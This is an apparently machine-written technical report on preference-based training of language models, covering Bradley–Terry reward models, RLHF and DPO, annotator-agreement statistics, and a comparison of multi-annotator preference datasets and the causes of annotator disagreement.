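# Training Language Models on Preferences from Many Annotators: Data, Aggregation and Optimisation

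## From human comparisons to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. At that stage, it may answer a question or continue it with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human preferences. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. The best-known such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

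The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) divides post-training into three kinds: imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. The third is the newest and takes a growing share of the computing budget. Preference training is still used because no program can check whether an answer is warm enough, too long, or fair to both sides of a quarrel. People often disagree about such things, so a training run has to turn their conflicting judgments into one signal.

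In this report, an annotator is a person who judges model responses. An item is a prompt and the candidate responses shown for it. A comparison is one annotator's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another.

### What the annotator does

In PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries, annotators wrote their own prompts. Each then saw up to four responses from different models and rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same people, explains that the software recorded each slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that annotators would not anchor on it.

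Other projects ask annotators to rank several responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training method later RLHF work followed. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, a single pass caused the reward model to overfit. The team instead kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in training.

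Whatever interface annotators used, the usual training record consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. It omits the strength of the preference, so two responses that an annotator scored 90 and 20 produce the same kind of record as two scored 61 and 60. Lambert notes that even early work that measured preference between two responses on an eight-point scale reduced the answer to a binary signal before training. One exception is Meta's Llama 2, which was trained using a loss with a margin that required a wider gap in score where the annotators' ratings were further apart.

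### Scores: the Bradley–Terry model

The next step in RLHF is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Nobody tells the reward model what any score should be, since the data contain only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, supplies the link between the two:

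P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap in score into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives about 0.12. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

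Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss:

L(r) = − average of ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is an average over all comparisons in the dataset. A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores well above the rejected one, and a lot when the rejected response scores higher.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. Each label pulls the gap between the two scores towards the response it favours, with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model currently gives the other response. At a gap of zero, every label pulls with strength 0.5, so the 70 labels for A outweigh the 30 for B and the gap widens in A's favour. As it widens, the labels for A pull less and the labels for B pull more. They balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.7,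 because 70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7. The gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the general form, in which the fitted gap is the logarithm of wins over losses, up to a scaling constant. If all 100 annotators had preferred A, the formula would give an infinite gap, and only limits on training would keep the scores finite.

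Real datasets rarely look like this example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The reward model is then trained on one label for each of many roughly similar comparisons, and the effects of conflicting labels balance across them. The arithmetic is the same, but which comparisons count as similar depends on the network.

### Moving the policy

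The language model under training is called the policy, written π(y | x): the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Let π₀ be the starting model, normally one that has already learned to imitate good answers. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts from a training set and responses that the policy generates. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀. It is calculated by averaging ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β allows a larger move. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and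 it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score over β. (Some authors define β the other way round. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the penalty by 1/β, so their larger β means a larger move.)

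In the 70–30 example, if the starting model gives A and B equal probability and we ignore all other responses, the formula gives odds of A against B after training of exp(0.85/β), which is 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the policy produces A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 0.5, it produces A about 84% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1, so the trained model almost never writes B, even though 30% of annotators preferred it. The modest gap between the reward model's scores for A and B still reflected that minority, but the optimisation removed almost all sign of it from the policy. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

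### Doing without the reward model

RLHF in this form is laborious. The developer trains a separate reward model, samples fresh responses throughout training, and runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by solving the formula above for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one score is subtracted from another. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. Substituting into the earlier loss gives one that involves the policy alone:

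L(π) = − average of ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Each logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training, and β times that logarithm is the response's implied score. A training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the rejected response has the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

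In the 70–30 example, DPO converges when the difference inside σ is 0.85, which gives the same policy as RLHF. With real networks and limited data, the two methods can reach different policies, and Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still tends to give better results. But DPO takes much less compute, and researchers use it widely. Kirk and colleagues used it to train on PRISM, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used it in *Human or Synthetic?* to compare human labels with machine-generated ones.

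### One scale for everybody

Neither loss includes a variable for the annotator. Kirk and colleagues stored an identifier with every comparison, but the standard DPO loss, which they used for the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, doesn't use it. The loss averages all comparisons in the same way, whether they come from a nurse in Kenya or a student in Chile.

The omission assumes that annotators are interchangeable and make noisy judgements on one shared scale. In one imaginary population, all annotators share the same view of A and B, but the choice is close and their attention wanders, so each picks A with probability 0.7 on any given occasion. In another, 70% of annotators always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. If everyone labels the item once, both populations give A about 70% of the votes, which produces the same gap of about 0.85 and the same policy. The Bradley–Terry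 model, read as an account of how people choose, describes only the first population.

Halpern and colleagues point out that standard preference training assumes conflicting labels are noise around a common truth. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists refinements that give each annotator a reliability γ, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(γ · (r(A) − r(B))). A careless annotator gets a low γ and counts for less, but all annotators still share one set of scores. If γ cannot fall below zero, someone who consistently wants the opposite of the majority ends up with a γ near zero, just like someone who clicks at random. Several successors to DPO change the loss, but according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), they all keep the single reward.

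The assumption is plausible for many prompts, where one answer is plainly better and the differences between labels may well be mostly mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence for it when they split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the group left out. The reward models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. This small drop suggests that the annotators shared something like a scale, but they were an unusual group. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. It then gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to a particular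 group's preferences, and wrote that where annotators disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target.

When the assumption fails, fitting still produces a score that looks like a measurement of quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a score fitted to pooled comparisons reflects a rule for combining people's preferences, rather than a neutral "human preference". *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identified that rule as a relative of the Borda count, an old voting method.

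### How much annotators agree

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the annotators who produced their training data. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators would agree by chance, which is 50% of the time when there are two options and choices are evenly split.

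Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators label 100 items, each choose the longer response half the time, and agree on 80 items, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Suppose a second pair each choose the longer response on 90 items and agree on 84. By chance, they would both pick the longer response 81% of the time and both pick the shorter 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82 and κ = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The second pair agrees more often, but nearly all of that agreement comes from a shared habit of picking the longer response.

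The two measures also diverge in practice. On helpfulness items, Banerjee and colleagues found 76% agreement and a κ of 0.50 between one of their annotators and a language model judge. Two model judges agreed with each other more often (84%) but had a lower κ (0.44). The two human annotators agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness (κ = 0.58) but only 60% on summaries (κ = 0.21). Each of these human comparisons used 50 items, so the 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

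An average can also hide how disagreement is spread across items, so very different training datasets can have the same agreement rate. Agreement of 73% could mean that annotators split about 84 to 16 on nearly every item, or that they are unanimous on 46% of items and evenly divided on the rest.

Both measures also fail to distinguish noise from differences in taste. In both of the imaginary populations above, two annotators drawn at random agree about A and B 58% of the time. Telling the populations apart requires asking the same people twice, because the waverers would often change their answers and the others never would. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, and many do not record which annotator gave each label.

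When annotators disagree, is the cause error, an unclear prompt, or a real difference in what people want? And how does training handle their labels when the loss can represent only one scale?

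## What multi-annotator preference datasets contain

A multi-annotator preference dataset keeps many annotators' labels separate and includes several labels per item, annotator identifiers, or both. Researchers need several people's labels on the same item to find out why annotators disagree, and many labels linked by an identifier to learn one person's preferences. Few public datasets offer both identifiers and several labels per item on a large scale.

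### The features that matter

The number of labels per item limits how clearly disagreement shows. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A single label cannot reveal the split. With four annotators drawn at random, about 25% of such items will get unanimous labels and look uncontroversial. With ten, about 3% will.

The number of items per annotator likewise matters for learning about a person, but only if the data include annotator identifiers. Annotator profiles (age, country, religion and so on) also let researchers compare groups or reweight the sample to match a population.

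Annotators who write their own prompts ask about things they care about, but nobody else judges the same item. Projects that want several labels per item therefore usually supply the prompts. The source of the candidate responses also matters, because annotators can express a preference only among the responses they see.

The label may be a plain choice, a graded choice ("slightly better", "much better"), a separate rating for each response, or any of these with a written explanation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose ratings partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that rating takes more effort, which adds noise, and that ratings are less comparable between people than rankings. Coarse scales also miss small preferences. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset rated responses on a five-point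 scale and also compared them directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

### Several labels as quality control

Anthropic's HH dataset (for "helpful" and "harmless") dates from April 2022 and belongs to the first generation of general preference datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons in it from 115 annotators, all in English. One annotator labelled each prompt, and the release does not separate the labels by annotator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rates the dataset as poor quality by later standards, because the responses came from a few weak models and the project did little to check its annotators' work.

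For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA used at least three annotators per response, up from one in an earlier dataset, because its first trials suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts for helpfulness and four other qualities. If three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the item. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share conversations, and most of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models.

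The extra labels served to find one reliable verdict. For the direct comparisons, annotators chose a grade from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, so that they had to favour one response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped items whose three labels spanned more than two points or whose average rounded to zero.

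Suppose four annotators give −3, −2, −2 and 3. The rule discards the 3 and records −2, which hides the fact that one annotator strongly preferred the other response. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the item is excluded from training. Since no annotator can answer zero, three labels that favour different responses either span more than two points or average to roughly zero, so the retained labels for every item that reaches training all favour the same response.

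This filtering greatly increases reported agreement. The raw labels score 0.489 on a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Dropping outliers and widely split items raises this to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raises it to 0.878. The later HelpSteer3 dataset has a κ of 0.890 after similar filtering, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to the filter and partly to careful recruitment. A high κ in such a dataset is weak evidence of how often annotators agreed before filtering.

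The original HelpSteer2 ratings went through even heavier selection. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations, including those of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. That rule removes careless annotators, but also anyone whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preference and say they set their threshold with this in mind. The data worked well for their purpose. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better response in 88.8% of cases on a standard test, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on HH, although better candidate responses may account for some of the gain.

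The public files at first contained only the merged result, which was a problem for anyone studying disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and published the separate labels for HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, with help from the datasets' creators.

HelpSteer3 is larger and more open. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models, grading their preference and explaining it in one or two sentences. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset card shows up to three individual labels for each item. In one coding example, the three annotators gave −1, −3 and −2. The sample records contain no annotator identifier, so a reader cannot tell whether the person who gave −3 always gives such strong scores. Any fourth or fifth label, an outlier by construction, is also missing.

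MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators could declare a tie, and they gave an overall judgement as well as separate ones for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* reports 227 annotators, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 189. The data include an identifier for each annotator. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained on the separate labels and dropped the ties, which made up 26% of all rows.

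### Datasets built to record differences

Three other projects set out to capture variation between people. The oldest, DICES, contains safety judgements rather than preferences. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In DICES-350, 123 annotators each judged all 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns. The team removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation. A larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 judgements per conversation from annotators in India and the United States.

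PRISM has the richest annotator profiles. Its annotators first filled in a survey about their background and values, and described in their own words how an AI should behave. Each was then asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, with one annotator per prompt. The opening responses came from a pool of 21 models, which were instructed to stay within 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings. More than half of the ratings come from later turns, each with two responses from the annotator's favourite model. Kirk and colleagues found that responses from the same model were more alike, and their scores closer together, than responses from different models.

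Community Alignment, from Meta, is the largest of the three. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, an annotator picked one of four responses, which implies three pairwise preferences. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. They wrote some of the opening prompts and all of the later ones, and the project supplied the remaining opening prompts. For the first turn, Zhang, Milli and colleagues prompted a model to write three deliberately different responses and added an ordinary Llama response as the fourth.

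Two datasets from September 2026 have narrower aims. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a platform where experts write prompts that show where a model departs from a chosen set of norms. They label each response "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and can write a better one. The project promises to release its data on publication. *BA-DPO* adds Signed-UltraFeedback, which has invented signatures on its responses and synthetic labels generated with known biases.

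| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Labels per item | Form of label | What the release keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1 | Choice | No separation by annotator |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after checks) | 123 (104 after checks) | Answers to 16 safety questions | Identifiers and demographics |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 ratings | 1,500 | 1 | Rating from 1 to 100; comment on each conversation | Identifiers and detailed profiles |
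| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 | 3–5 collected | Five-point ratings; graded choices added later | Merged labels at first, separate labels later |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 | 3–5 collected, up to 3 published | Graded choice with reason | Separate labels, no identifier in sample records |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 189 or 227 | 4 | Graded choice, ties allowed | Separate labels with identifiers |
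| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Choice among four, 44% with reason | Separate labels, many per annotator |

### Crossed and nested designs

DICES-350 has a fully crossed design, in which many people judge the same items, while PRISM has a nested design, in which each person judges their own items. The design affects what researchers can conclude about people from each dataset.

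In a hypothetical example, two annotators each write one prompt. Ana asks how to cope with a death, and Ben asks about a tax deadline. Each rates a long answer and a short one, and the table shows how many points higher the long answer scored.

| Judgement | Observed | If the people differ | If the prompts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on Ana's prompt | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Ben on Ben's prompt | −10 | −10 | −10 |
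| Ana on Ben's prompt | missing | +40 | −10 |
| Ben on Ana's prompt | missing | −10 | +40 |

Perhaps Ana likes long answers and Ben doesn't, or perhaps everyone likes a long answer about grief and a short one about tax. Both explanations fit the two observed ratings exactly. They differ only in how Ana would rate the tax answers and how Ben would rate the grief answers, and a nested design never collects those ratings.

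In symbols, annotator i's rating gap on prompt j is

y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ij

Here m is the overall average, a_i is the annotator's general taste, b_j is the effect of the prompt, c_ij is anything specific to that annotator on that prompt, and e_ij is noise. If we ignore the last two terms, the nested data give only the sum (a_Ana − a_Ben) + (b_grief − b_tax) = 50. In a crossed design, both annotators judge the same prompt, so b_j cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Separating c_ij from e_ij still requires the same annotator to label the same prompt more than once.

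Collecting more prompts from each person helps only if their choice of topic is unrelated to who they are, and in PRISM the two are related. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into topics and tested whether identity predicted topic, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the links they tested were significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. The ranking of models also depended on topic and region. One model did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in open ones, while another ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. In nested data, a regional difference could therefore come partly from what people in that region asked.

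Kirk and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They compare models on a subset of 1,246 people who held equal numbers of each kind of conversation. They also look for clusters of people who happened to enter similar prompts, such as seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, which is evidence that the people themselves differ. But the clusters are small, and people in the same cluster could have seen different responses.

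A crossed design covers fewer prompts than a nested one for the same number of labels, because several annotators label each prompt. The 36,400 judgements that remain in DICES-350 cover 350 conversations, but could have covered 36,400 with one judgement each. A nested design also records what people choose to ask, which a list of supplied prompts cannot do.

Most datasets with several labels per item fall between the two designs, and two annotators can have few items in common. In DICES-350, any two annotators share all 350 conversations. In MultiPref, which has four labels on each of 10,461 items, an average pair of annotators shares between two and four items, depending on which count of annotators is right. In HelpSteer2, the average is about 0.1. Data with so little overlap can show that an item is divisive, but they offer little direct evidence on whether two particular people regularly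 disagree. Community Alignment mixes the designs. Its 2,582 prompts shared by many annotators account for at least 11% of its comparisons, and the prompts that annotators wrote themselves are nested.

### Which dataset was first

Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt, setting DICES aside because it concerns safety. As a general statement, the claim is wrong. MultiPref has four labels per item and HelpSteer2 has three to five, and both date from 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 dataset with multiple judgements on artificially generated prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues may have overlooked the 2024 datasets because these first appeared with merged labels.

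The same paper's conclusion makes a narrower claim, that Community Alignment was the first dataset to combine overlapping annotators with written explanations. But HelpSteer3 had both in March 2025, with separate scores and reasons from up to three people per item. Community Alignment differs from these general preference datasets in having ten or more annotators on each of thousands of prompts, and many labels from each annotator. Its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

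### Who is missing

The 75 countries in PRISM are the annotators' countries of birth. All the annotators spoke English and were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Kirk and colleagues matched samples in Britain and the United States to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies to spread the rest across regions. They report that the whole sample still skews White, Western and educated, and that the two national samples add to the skew towards countries that already dominate AI research.

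Community Alignment includes annotators who do not work in English, but none of its five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Its balanced subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators and are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. A separate survey of 15,000 people by the same project also balanced its samples on education and region. All annotators for HelpSteer2 and DICES-350 lived in the United States. HelpSteer3 drew annotators from many more countries but required a relevant degree for science items and work experience for programming items. Such requirements make more sense for judging whether an answer is correct than for judging whether it is too long.

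Researchers may also deliberately choose a sample that differs from the population. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity, so that small groups would be large enough to compare. Recruitment fell short of this plan, and 49 of the 104 remaining annotators belonged to the youngest group. A plain average over a balanced sample gives small groups more weight than their share of the country's population. Researchers can correct this by reweighting if the data include annotator profiles, but not if the labels have been merged.

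Kirk and colleagues tested how much the sample of annotators affects which model is chosen. They repeatedly drew a group of PRISM annotators, let the group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten picked poor models more often than groups of 100. In the American data, groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the whole population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people picked models that the whole population rated, on average, at least as highly as those picked by mixed groups, but these models suited non-White people less well.

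## Why annotators disagree, and whether reward models register it

Two annotators may choose different responses for at least four reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that each annotator is judging answers to a different question. They may have different tastes, for example in length or tone. Or they may have different values, for example about whether a model should help with a certain request at all. In each case, the dataset records the same two labels, one for response A and one for response B.

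Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve the word "error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce such errors, but they cannot remove disagreement that arises because people want different things. Xu and Plank admit that telling error from legitimate disagreement is still hard in practice.

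| Cause | If the same person judges again | If someone makes the prompt specific | What a written reason would mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label often changes | Disagreement remains | Something untrue of the response, or nothing relevant |
| Ambiguous prompt | The label stays if the person reads the prompt the same way | Disagreement shrinks | What the user meant |
| Taste | The label stays | Disagreement remains | Length, layout, tone or difficulty |
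| Values | The label stays | Disagreement remains | Harm, fairness or what a model ought to do |

On a single item, only an annotator's written reason can show whether a preference reflects taste or values, and annotators may leave out their real reason or not know it. Their choices on other items can help, because someone who rejects an answer about drugs on principle should also reject similar answers.

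### Asking the same person twice

Annotators are rarely asked to judge the same pair of responses twice, and when they are, they often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later they judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. This consistency was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

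Ten people are too few to estimate this number reliably, but wavering on this scale would often split the vote even among annotators who share the same underlying preference. Suppose that everyone leans towards the same response on a given item, and that each judgement follows this leaning with probability p. A person then repeats a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. Four such annotators would be unanimous on only 41% of items (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and split on the other 59%.

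People also contradict themselves in PRISM. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two near-identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 44 inconsistencies that involved exactly the same prompt and response. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for one neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

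This classification is based largely on the topic of the exchange, since people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another. A simpler explanation for some cases is that PRISM annotators rated several responses side by side, so the same greeting could look good next to one set of alternatives and poor next to another.

Asking annotators to repeat their labels does not reveal every source of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent but still disagree with someone who reads it as "emotionally supportive". With repeated labels from several people, researchers can at least separate the sources statistically. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into a part due to the item, a stable part due to the annotator, and a part that varies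 from one occasion to the next. An extended version also lets the right answer differ between people. They found evidence for all of these components, but the labels in their dataset were judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, for which right answers are easier to defend than for preferences.

### What divides annotators

When a dataset has no repeats, researchers can look for a cause by reading the items annotators disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. They counted an item as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, and left out items on which every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

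Agreement was low in both datasets. Weighted Cohen's κ, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure uses the difference between each annotator's separate ratings of the two responses, not the later direct comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging items from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new items from each dataset to check whether they applied the list in the same way. An item could have more than one cause.

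| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how long and detailed the response is | 38% | 44% |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
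| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. Underspecified tasks are another cause. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a reliable database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Disagreements about refusals come closest to differences in values. They are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to draw out harmful answers, and nearly absent from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from ordinary ChatGPT use. The mix of causes therefore depends heavily on which prompts a project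 chooses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of cases. The hand coding cannot support so firm a claim. The samples are small, so a figure of 38% has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 items and about seven with 50. The coders agreed only moderately (κ of 0.59 and 0.58 for exact matches). More importantly, their list of causes has no category for annotators' slips. Its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive. A coder who sees a long answer and a short one can attribute a disagreement to length even if one annotator clicked the wrong button. Pairs on which everyone agrees may differ in length just as often, and the percentages would be more informative alongside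 that baseline.

### More than one acceptable answer

A comparison also forces annotators to pick a winner, so two people who choose differently may each have been happy with both responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysian participants three responses to each prompt and asked whether each response was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts about contested local matters, such as language policy and religion. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Training towards only the most accepted response would discard the others. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, for which some people would accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

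The result provides little evidence on whether different communities accept the same responses, because Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random rather than by group. The headline figure is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The more useful finding is that participants accepted more than one response to a prompt in 70% of cases. Some of the split votes in ordinary preference datasets probably come from people who would have accepted either answer.

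### Reward models and divisive pairs

A reward model could reflect disagreement without any information about its cause, by scoring the two responses in a pair closer together when annotators disagree about them than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B. They trained one set of models on the majority label for each item and another on each annotator's individual label, then evaluated both sets on 500 held-out items from each dataset.

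One of these models predicted HelpSteer2's merged ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the two responses was 1.57 where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they diverged. On the diverging pairs where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34. The Bradley–Terry models also favoured one response on divisive pairs almost as decisively as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual label.

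Zhang and colleagues used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model's scores pick out divisive pairs. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly drawn diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly drawn agreed pair. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, a narrower gap in score counts as a sign of divisiveness, so the ranking is correct if the diverging pair has a gap of 0.4 and the agreed pair a gap of 1.5.

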